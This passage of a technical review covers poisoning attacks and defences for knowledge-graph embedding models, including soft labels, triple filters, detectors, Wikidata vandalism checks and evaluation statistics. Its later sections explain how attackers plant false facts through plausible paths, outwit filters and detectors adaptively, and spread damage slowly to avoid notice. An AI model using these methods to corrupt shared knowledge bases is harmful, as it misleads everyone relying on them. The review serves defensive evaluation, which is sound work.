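With the usual hard labels of 1 and 0, training keeps raising the scores of the triples in the graph, including the false ones. *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Memariani, Röder and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of softer label.

Label smoothing takes a share ε of the target probability from the recorded answer and spreads it evenly over all K candidates. *probly* (2026) defines the resulting targets as 1 − ε + ε/K for the recorded answer and ε/K for each of the others. Label relaxation replaces the single target with a range. It accepts any prediction that gives the other candidates at most α in total, and penalises any other prediction by its distance from that range. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) traces smoothing to a 2016 paper and relaxation to a 2021 paper.

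Suppose there are five candidates for Einstein's birthplace, ε and α are both 0.1, and the model currently gives Ulm a probability of 0.93.

| Labels | Target for Ulm | Target for the others | Effect on Ulm's 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0 each | Pushes it up |
| Smoothed | 0.92 | 0.02 each | Pushes it slightly down |
| Relaxed | At least 0.9 | At most 0.1 in total | None |

Many embedding models judge each candidate separately, so their labels need not add up to 1. Memariani and colleagues give 0.95 and 0.05 as example smoothed labels. For the loss in the first section, the gradient with respect to the score f is σ(f) − y, where y is the label. If a false triple in the training data starts at σ(f) = 0.1, smoothing reduces the initial size of the gradient only from 0.9 to 0.85. Smoothing has more effect later in training, because the gradient falls to zero once the score reaches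 about 2.9, where σ(f) is 0.95. It therefore keeps the model from becoming ever more certain of a false triple, but does little to stop the model from learning it.

The best ε varies with the model and the graph. Memariani and colleagues first searched for it with 50 training runs for each combination of model and graph. They also tried an adaptive version that changes ε during training. It tracks the divergence between the model's predictions and their targets, raises ε when a change in that divergence suggests overconfidence, and lowers it when the model seems to be generalising well. They concluded that the adaptive version worked better than the search and needed less computation.

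### What the 48 groups might be

Across 8,760 experiments, soft labels gave a significantly higher MRR than hard labels in 41 of 48 groups. The experiments tested six embedding models (DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, RotatE, MuRE and Keci) on five datasets (UMLS, KINSHIP, WN18RR, NELL-995-h100 and FB15k-237), with random noise ranging from none to 64%.

It isn't clear what a group is. Memariani and colleagues explain the 48 groups as eight noise levels across five graphs, but that makes 40. Eight noise levels for each of six models would give 48, so each group may be one model at one noise level, with the graphs combined.

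Each group compared seven soft-label methods with hard labels. If none of the methods helped, chance would produce a significant winner in roughly 8 of the 48 groups with a two-sided test, or 15 with a one-sided test. The benefit is therefore very likely real. Fixed label relaxation and one of its adaptive versions are not listed as significant winners, so the evidence is better for smoothing than for relaxation.

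A count of significant groups doesn't show how large the gains were or whether they grew with the noise. Smoothing can also help on clean data, as a little random corruption sometimes did in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments. A method that raises accuracy equally with and without false triples is useful, but it doesn't make the model more resistant to them.

### Giving doubtful triples less weight

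Soft labels treat every triple alike. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?*, instead gave each triple a confidence C, which multiplies its part of the loss:

loss = Σ C(h, r, t) × max(0, γ − f(h, r, t) + f(h′, r′, t′))

Here (h′, r′, t′) is a false triple generated for contrast. The loss is zero once the real triple outscores it by the margin γ.

In the simplest version, every triple starts with a confidence of 1. Each time the model fails to score it better than its generated rival by the margin, its confidence is multiplied by 0.9. Each time the model succeeds, the confidence rises by 0.0001, up to 1. Ten failures in a row reduce the confidence to 0.35, and it then takes about 6,500 successes to return to 1. A true triple that the model is slow to learn can also lose weight this way.

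The Einstein example shows what a lower weight can do. One genuine fact fits best when the first number in his vector is 1, and one false fact fits best when it is 1.8. If the false fact has weight c and the genuine one has weight 1, the number settles at

(1 + 1.8c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1 this is 1.4 and Munich outranks Ulm as his birthplace, but with c = 0.35 it is 1.21 and Ulm stays first.

It is hard to tell which fact is false. When the vector is at 1.4, the genuine fact and the false one both miss by 0.4, so a rule based on fit alone would lower both weights equally and leave the vector where it was. With nine genuine facts, the vector settles at 1.08. The false fact then stands out because it misses by 0.72, while the genuine ones miss by 0.08. But Ulm ranks first in that case even without a defence, so a check based on fit works best where a false triple does the least harm.

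Xie and colleagues therefore also looked for other evidence in the graph, using paths of up to two steps between the head and the tail. One measure is how often that kind of path occurs together with the relation in question. Another compares the relation's vector with the sum of the vectors along the path. Both give more weight to paths with few branches. If the first step leads to two entities and the second leads from one of them to five, including the tail, the path's reliability is 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1.

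The tests used FB15k with added false triples, equal to 10%, 20% and 40% of the number of true ones. The entities in each false triple were of the right type for the relation, so Jane Austen might become the author of *Hamlet*, but soccer could not. The table gives TransE's Hits@10 as a percentage; on the clean graph it was 64.7%.

| False triples added | No defence | Confidence based on fit |
|---|---|---|
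| 10% | 59.8 | 61.8 |
| 20% | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| 40% | 51.8 | 56.9 |

The weights recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy at each noise level. The paths improved the detection of false triples but not the predictions.

Detection was precise only for the most obvious errors. When the full method flagged enough triples to catch 10% of the false ones, between 84% and 94% of the flagged triples were false. On the graph with the least noise, this would catch about 4,600 of the 46,408 false triples and wrongly flag roughly 300 to 900 true ones.

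### Removing triples before training

Later methods make a yes-or-no decision about each triple. NoiGAN, covered in a survey by Sharma and colleagues, trains two networks against each other. One generates false triples, and the other learns to tell them from the graph's own triples and supplies the confidence weights. Weights of exactly 0 or 1 worked better than intermediate ones.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, train a small decision program for each relation. It goes through the relation's triples one at a time and decides whether to keep each one. It bases the decision on the vectors of the triple and on the average head and tail of the triples it has already kept. The embedding model then trains on what remains, and the program receives the reward

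R = average score of the kept triples + α × share of triples kept

Without the second term, the program kept only a few high-scoring triples and threw away most of the true ones.

The next table gives MRR when the false triples added to the graph equal 40% of the true ones. The score filter is a simple control that trains a model, deletes the lowest-scoring triples and retrains. The learned filter shares information between similar relations on FB15k-237 but treats each relation separately on WN18RR, where that worked better.

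| Model | FB15k-237: no defence | Score filter | NoiGAN | Learned filter | WN18RR: no defence | Score filter | NoiGAN | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.199 |
| DistMult | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.371 | 0.379 | 0.392 | 0.404 |
| ConvE | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.389 | 0.401 |
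| RotatE | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.411 | 0.426 |

The learned filter raised MRR by 7% to 18% at this noise level, but only by 2% to 7% when the added noise was 10%. It also helped after Zhang and colleagues removed 80% of the true triples from FB15k-237, although DistMult's gain was negligible (from 0.033 to 0.034).

In later experiments on the same noisy versions of FB15k, the confidence-weighting method of Xie and colleagues raised TransE's Hits@10 by less than one percentage point, compared with two to five in the original paper. Undefended TransE scored higher in the later experiments than in the original paper, so part of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline.

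Filtering also deletes true facts. At 10% noise on FB15k-237, the score filter deleted a tenth of the triples. Only 27,211 of the 299,326 triples were false, so it deleted at least 2,700 true ones. For the learned filter, Zhang and colleagues report F1, which does not separate deleted true facts from missed false ones. In a further test, the score filter kept exactly as many triples as the learned filter. It did no better than no defence for TransE on FB15k-237, so the learned filter's advantage came from which triples it removed, not how many.

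### Newer detectors

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents CAGED, a detector that uses contrastive learning to help judge how credible each triple is. Contrastive learning trains a model by comparing altered views of the same data. A gate in CAGED's network also reduces the influence of doubtful triples on their neighbours' vectors. HEAR, another detector, checks a triple against the paths between its two entities.

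*A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that the main obstacle to testing such detectors is that few graphs come with reliable labels for their errors. It also reports that about 26% of the triples (some 600,000) in NELL, a graph that software extracted from the web, are wrong. Detecting errors in such a graph is worthwhile even if nobody attacks it.

A language model could check triples against knowledge from outside the graph, which these detectors lack. Yang and colleagues ran the closest test so far, using a GPT-4 filter that missed most of the false abstracts.

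*Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, which the Bio-Ontology Research Group presented at ESWC in 2026, uses noise-tolerant training to protect the vectors. It also adds a certified radius, within which changes to the vectors cannot alter a given prediction. The guarantee does not cover poisoned triples, because training on a false triple produces vectors that are wrong from the start.

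### Random errors and chosen ones

The noise tests contain many more false triples than an attacker might add. Suppose a filter flags 90% of false triples and 1% of true ones. On FB15k-237 with 10% noise, about 90% of the triples it flags are false. If an attacker has added only 100 false triples, it flags 90 of them along with about 2,700 true ones, so only about 3% of the flagged triples are false, and a person would have to review about 30 to find each false one.

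Triples chosen by an attacker can also look more credible than random ones. The first path measure of Xie and colleagues is essentially the confidence of a Horn rule, calculated by counting. Zhao and colleagues used Horn rules in their attack, including the false rule that people were born in the country where they studied. If the graph links 1,000 people to a country through their place of study, and 300 of them were born there, the path gives a birth triple a confidence of about 0.3. If the attacker adds 400 false birth triples that follow the rule, this confidence rises to 0.7 for both true and false triples.

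The second path measure has the same weakness. When TransE learns a false rule, the relation's vector moves closer to the sum of the vectors along the path, and the measure counts this closeness as evidence of credibility. The original tests could not reveal this problem because they used random false triples, which follow no rule. No published experiment seems to have tested this defence against the rule-guided attack.

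Other attackers plant the supporting paths themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe an attack by You and colleagues that finds chains of relations which usually accompany the target relation. The attack fills these chains with entities of the right types, choosing those that most raise the false target's score. A detector that looks for supporting paths would then find some for the false target.

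An attacker can mislead the learned filter more directly because the filter's reward is the average score of the triples it keeps. An untargeted attacker may gain little by adding high-scoring triples to evade the filter, since such additions usually do little harm to overall accuracy. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to plant one particular falsehood. Filters helped against the plausible links planted in the drug-ranking and multi-step-query attacks only when they also removed many true facts.

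Memariani and colleagues tested soft labels only on random noise. They list systematic extraction errors as future work. Such errors would resemble an attack more closely because the same mistake recurs throughout the graph.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In security research, the usual test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. If D is the filter, the attacker's problem from the first section becomes

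choose G′ to maximise J(θ(D(G′))), subject to |G′ △ G| ≤ δ

A crude version would be easy to build. The attacker trains a copy of the filter on the public graph, generates false triples, and discards those that the copy flags. If the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to generate ten times as many candidates to fill the same budget, which takes more computing time but no extra edits. The surviving triples might do less damage, but measuring the difference would require an experiment.

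No such experiment on filters for embedding models appears to exist. In the October 2025 version of their survey, Sharma and colleagues found only one paper on defending these models against deliberate attacks, by a different Zhang and colleagues. Its method trains a generator of false triples against a discriminator, as NoiGAN does. It also trains models on different parts of the graph around a target triple and compares their outputs, assuming that some parts are clean. The generator adapts by learning to fool the discriminator, which is different from learning to harm the final model.

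The papers on attacks leave the same gap. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues kept the attack budgets small so that the edits would be hard to detect, but they did not run a detector on the poisoned graphs.

### Controls at the source

An operator can also make the graph harder to edit. Wikidata lets contributors approve or reject statements, and the builders of YAGO2 had people judge selected facts. Xie and colleagues call such work extremely labour-intensive. Memariani and colleagues say that automatic fact-checking needs a trusted reference and is resource-intensive on large graphs. None of these studies measures how many planted triples a review would catch.

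Limiting how many edits each account can make should work better against untargeted attacks than targeted ones, though nobody seems to have tested this. Changing 2% of FB15k-237 takes about 5,400 edits. At 50 edits a day, an attacker with one account would need 109 days, and would need 109 accounts to finish in a day. A targeted attack that needs only one false triple would stay under the limit.

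Withholding plausibility scores probably helps little against poisoning when an attacker can train surrogate models on a public graph. A separate reason to withhold them is that researchers have used them to work out which triples were in a model's training data.

Recording where each triple came from has some indirect support. In experiments by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, access to the original source code helped agents reject forgeries. A history of edits is the only one of these measures that could undo a deletion. Confidence weights and filters apply only to triples that are present, so they cannot restore a true fact that an attacker has removed, and deletions often do more damage than additions.

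## How far can the measured damage be trusted?

Researchers have judged most of these attacks and defences by the change in MRR after a model trains on the altered graph. But a model's predictions also change when it trains again on the same graph, so some of the measured damage may be chance. Méroué and colleagues show how large this variation is in five-seed experiments on clean graphs, covering 20 combinations of model and graph. The seeds control the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the generated false triples and dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training.

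### How large an effect has to be

Let s be the standard deviation of MRR between runs. If an experimenter trains n clean and n poisoned models, and both kinds vary equally, a difference between their averages stands out from chance when it exceeds roughly

2s√(2/n)

The table applies this formula to some of the results. The last two columns give the smallest detectable loss, as a percentage of MRR.

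| Model and graph | Average MRR | s | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.422 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.315 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.312 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.194 | 0.002 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| R-GCN, CoDEx-S | 0.350 | 0.017 | 14 | 6 |
| RotatE, WN18RR | 0.326 | 0.039 | 34 | 15 |

In 16 of the 20 combinations, a loss of 3% would be detectable even with single runs. These thresholds are rough because s is estimated from only five runs and poisoned models may vary more than clean ones.

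By this standard, the large losses in earlier sections are real. Rule-guided additions reduced DistMult's MRR on WN18RR by 38%, about fifty times the threshold for single runs. The comparisons between an attack and its random control are less reliable. On FB15k-237, Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 0.001 between rule-guided and random deletion for TransE, which could easily be due to chance. For RotatE on WN18RR, Memariani and colleagues reported a loss of 14.6% from the worst bin and 6.9% from random corruption, averaged over six runs. If their RotatE results varied as much as those in the table, even a gap twice as large would be barely distinguishable from chance.

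Using the same seed for the clean and the poisoned model doesn't remove the random variation between them, because adding or deleting triples changes the order in which the model sees the rest. Méroué and colleagues found that changing the order alone causes about as much variation in predictions as changing all the seeds together. Training with identical seeds on a different type of graphics processor had a similar effect. An experimenter should therefore train clean and poisoned models on the same hardware, and repeat the training of both.

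### The same score with different answers

Two models with almost the same MRR can give quite different answers. For each test query, Méroué and colleagues compared the ten highest-ranked entities from different runs. On average, two RotatE models shared only 4.3 of the ten on FB15k-237 and 2.3 on WN18RR. TransE was steadier, with nearly eight of the ten shared. For most combinations of model and graph, the top answer differed in roughly 40% of queries or more.

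MRR does not capture this because it depends only on the rank of the correct answer. If two models both rank the correct answer third, they get the same score even if they order all the other entities differently.

Experimenters who count changed answers therefore need a baseline from clean runs. On FB15k-237, two clean RotatE models share only 4.3 of their top ten answers, so a poisoned model that shared four with a clean one would not by itself be evidence of severe damage. The same problem affects tests on chosen facts, as Bhardwaj and colleagues showed by using random deletions as a control.

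Combining the rankings of five models by vote made predictions more stable, but some variation remained. Voting also multiplies the compute needed for training, and it cannot help an application that uses the vectors directly.

### Budgets as numbers of edits

Papers usually give untargeted budgets as percentages, which hide large differences in how many edits the attacker must make. The last column of the table shows how long Wikidata, at its usual rate of about ten edits a second, takes to receive as many edits as the 10% budget allows.

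| Graph | Training triples | 2% budget | 10% budget | Time on Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 5,216 | 104 | 522 | 52 seconds |
| WN18RR | 86,835 | 1,737 | 8,684 | 14 minutes |
| FB15k-237 | 272,115 | 5,442 | 27,212 | 45 minutes |
| A graph of a billion triples | 1,000,000,000 | 20 million | 100 million | 116 days |

No attacker could quietly make 20 million edits to a public graph. A budget of a few thousand edits is realistic only if the application uses a small extract of the graph and the attacker knows which extract. Percentages also aren't comparable across attack surfaces, because inverting a single label vector can add more than 40,000 false facts. By comparison, ROAR used 100 false facts, and the attack on drug rankings often needed one false abstract.

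### What happens to vandalism on Wikidata

Some of these edits would not last. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wikidata's volunteers look for vandalism using software that scores each edit. Heindorf and colleagues built an early research system in 2016 that used 47 features of the edit and its author. The Wikimedia Foundation's system, ORES, dates from the same year and was still in use when Trokhymovych and colleagues proposed a replacement. Their system turns each change into text, has a language model rate it, and combines the rating with information such as the age of the editor's account.

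The new system was tested on three months of edits that people had made through Wikidata's website. To catch 99% of the vandalism, volunteers would have to review 55% of the edits with ORES and 29% with the new system. With the new system, reviewing 9% of the edits would catch 90% of the vandalism, and reviewing 4% would catch 70%.

These rates would greatly weaken an untargeted attack. If volunteers caught 90% of 5,442 false edits to a graph the size of FB15k-237, 544 would remain, or 0.2% of the graph. To leave 2% in place, the attacker would have to make about 54,000 edits. An attacker who needs only one false triple would succeed about once in ten attempts.

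However, the rates may be too optimistic for planned attacks. Trokhymovych and colleagues treat an edit as vandalism if another editor reversed it, after removing cases such as edit wars. A false fact that nobody noticed therefore counts as a good edit in both the training and test data. They had an experienced editor label a sample, and the new system did about as well on it. But that editor could also miss a plausible falsehood. The code is public, and they acknowledge that someone could use it to design edits that escape detection.

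The type of edit also matters. In their data, editors reversed 35% of edits that removed something and 11% of those that added something. Reversed edits make up a larger share of the sample than of Wikidata as a whole, so only the difference between the two rates is informative. It suggests that deletions, which often do more damage to link prediction, may also be harder to keep in place. Some of the difference could come from who made the edits, because anonymous users made 14% of the removals and 7% of the additions.

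How fast editors respond matters because a model trains on a copy of the graph. If an operator downloads Wikidata once a month, a false triple has to survive only until the next download, and correcting it afterwards does not change the copy. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't say how long corrections typically take, but they report that vandalism of text lasts more than twice as long in other languages as in English. In 2017, someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to users who asked.

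### Planting a fact without lowering accuracy

*MaSS* (2023), an attack by You and colleagues, is meant to evade checks on both the edits and the model's accuracy. The attacker wants the model to predict one false fact and doesn't know the model's design. The attacker adds a path that implies the fact instead of adding the fact itself.

Suppose the false fact is (Einstein, citizen of, Norway), and the path uses the relations "lives in" and "located in". The entity in the middle must be a place to suit both relations, and Sharma and colleagues explain that a gradient-based search picks it. The attacker might then add (Einstein, lives in, Bergen), and (Bergen, located in, Norway) if the graph lacks it. The second triple is true, and the first is at least plausible.

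You and colleagues show that the attack's success depends on how plausible the model finds the triples on the path. TransE makes the reason easy to see. Let h be Einstein, e Bergen, t Norway, r "citizen of", and r₁ and r₂ the two relations in the chain. Then

‖h + r − t‖ ≤ ‖h + r₁ − e‖ + ‖e + r₂ − t‖ + ‖r − r₁ − r₂‖

The left side is the misfit of the false fact. The first two terms on the right are the misfits of the triples on the path, and the last measures how far the chain is from "citizen of". If all three are small, the false fact must score well, even though it is not in the graph.

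You et al. tested the attack on six embedding models. It succeeded without knowledge of their design, and the models continued to work normally on other queries. However, choosing entities of the right type disguises a false triple only weakly. A triple that gives "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem would pass a check that an anthem must be a piece of music, but any Bulgarian reader would notice the error. The experiments on embedding models cannot show how many such triples human editors would accept.

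### Why broad damage is harder to hide

Planting one fact barely changes overall accuracy. The FB15k-237 test set gives 40,932 queries, and a difference in TransE's MRR between single runs can be told from chance only above about 0.003, so roughly 115 correct answers could fall from first place to last before an operator could detect the change. An untargeted attack, by contrast, has to lower overall accuracy, which an operator is most likely to monitor. It also needs many more edits, any of which someone might notice.

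This protection depends on which facts the operator uses for testing. Zhao and colleagues altered only the training graph and tested on clean facts. An operator who sets aside a random part of a poisoned graph for testing gets a poisoned test set too. If the false triples follow a common rule, the model may predict the false test facts well, which would hide some of the damage. Deleted facts cannot appear in the test set. An operator can avoid both problems by checking every new model against the same set of human-verified facts.

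An attacker could also do the damage slowly. A loss of 0.5% a month would be hard to distinguish from chance in single TransE runs on FB15k-237, but it would add up to about 6% over a year. Detecting it would require comparing each model with a fixed earlier one rather than with the previous month's, and ordinary growth of the graph would make even that comparison less clear.

### Does a fall in MRR predict a fall in an application?

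Many applications use the entity vectors without predicting links. Portisch, Heist and Paulheim (2022), in *Knowledge graph embedding for data mining vs. knowledge graph embedding*, compare research on link prediction with research on data mining. The goal of link prediction is to separate true triples from false ones, and its tests use facts from the graph. Data mining uses the vectors to predict something outside the graph, such as a book's popularity, so similar entities need to have similar vectors.

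RDF2vec is designed for the second purpose. It takes random walks through the graph and records each one as a sequence of entities and relations, such as "Berlin, located in, Germany, part of, EU". It treats these sequences as sentences and trains a word-embedding program on them. Berlin and Mannheim get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts.

TransE can produce similar vectors too, since two cities linked to Germany by the same relation must lie close together. But an attack can lower its MRR without moving any entities. In the first section's example, Einstein was at (1, 0), "born in" was (0, 1), Ulm was at (1, 1) and Munich was at (1.5, 1). If poisoning moves only the relation, to (0.4, 1), the sum becomes (1.4, 1) and Munich ranks above Ulm. A program that groups entities by the distance between their vectors would still give the same output.

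Conversely, two clean DistMult models on FB15k-237 have nearly the same MRR, but on average they share only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. In *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023) question the common assumption that link-prediction models place similar entities close together.

Comparisons between embeddings also suggest that MRR is a poor guide to downstream performance. *Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning* (2025) reports an R² of about 0.1 between link prediction and downstream performance, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. *Repurposing Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Triple Representation via Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that the correlation between performance at link prediction and at sorting triples into classes was 0.43 on WN18RR and −0.64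 on FB15k-237. On FB15k-237, then, better link predictors tended to do worse at classification.

These figures compare different embeddings, not one model before and after an attack. Two models with different strengths can both get worse at every task when their graph is poisoned. The weak correlations mean that a loss of MRR is not enough to infer a loss on other tasks, but they do not show that the two losses are unrelated.

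### Testing two versions of one graph

A suitable test program already exists. *KGrEaT* (Heist, Hertling and Paulheim, 2023) takes a graph, trains several kinds of embedding on it and runs 26 tasks, including classification, clustering and recommendation. Everything except the graph stays the same, so an experimenter could use it to compare a clean graph with a poisoned one. Heist and colleagues did not test attacks, but they compared two versions of DBpedia. The table gives results for entities the system could find in the graph.

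| Task and measure | DBpedia 2016 | DBpedia 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 0.576 | 0.561 |
| Regression (error, lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| Clustering (accuracy) | 0.762 | 0.740 |
| Document similarity (rank correlation) | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Entity relatedness (rank correlation) | 0.135 | 0.179 |
| Analogies (accuracy) | 0.253 | 0.265 |
| Recommendation (F1) | 0.015 | 0.014 |

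The newer version did better on four tasks and worse on three. A poisoned graph could show a similarly mixed pattern, so testing a single application could be misleading. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the published averages don't include a measure of variation between training runs. Recommendation would also be a poor test of damage, because its F1 is already only 0.015 and can't fall much further.

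Portisch and colleagues cite a study that tested several embeddings with four learning algorithms. The choice of algorithm usually affected the results more than the choice of embedding, so an attack's effect on an application may also depend on the program that uses the vectors.

### What remains untested

No published study seems to have measured how the same untargeted attack affects both link prediction and several applications. Raman and colleagues tested altered graphs in question answering and recommendation, but their edits were meant to preserve accuracy, and they did not measure link prediction. *KG4RecEval* tested the effects of random damage only on recommenders.

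Sharma and colleagues, who searched the literature up to September 2024, call for research on attacks against the tasks that use embeddings, including untargeted attacks. They also call for research on attacks that alter a trained model's vectors to achieve a chosen result, and on defences that detect attacks as they happen. They found no work on whether embedding models adapt when a graph's contents change. This gap matters for poisoning because attack experiments normally use a fixed graph, while editors of a real graph keep adding facts and correcting errors.

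Their definition of robustness also shows how little a single experiment can prove. A model is robust if

loss on G′ / loss on G ≤ ε

for every altered graph G′ that is sufficiently similar to the original G, with ε ideally close to 1. An experiment tries only a few of these graphs. Large damage proves that a model is not robust, but small damage may only mean that the attack was poor.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

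A convincing test of an untargeted attack would need at least the following.

1. Five or more training runs each for the clean graph, the attacked graph and a control with the same number of random edits of the same kind, with averages and standard deviations. If the experimenter tries several versions of the attack, one set of runs should select the best and another should measure it.
2. The number of edits, what the attacker must know and control to make them, and how many survive a detector or human review.
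3. MRR and Hits@1 on verified facts, together with the overlap between clean and poisoned answers and the overlap between pairs of clean models.
4. Results for the same altered graphs in at least two applications, each with a version that uses no graph, since an application that ignores its graph cannot reveal damage to it.

This is feasible. On Heist and colleagues' hardware, a full evaluation took about 30 hours per graph: 20 to train the embeddings, 4 to match entities to the test data and 6 to run the tasks. Fifteen runs that share one matching step would take 394 hours, or about 16 days on one machine, plus the time to choose the edits.
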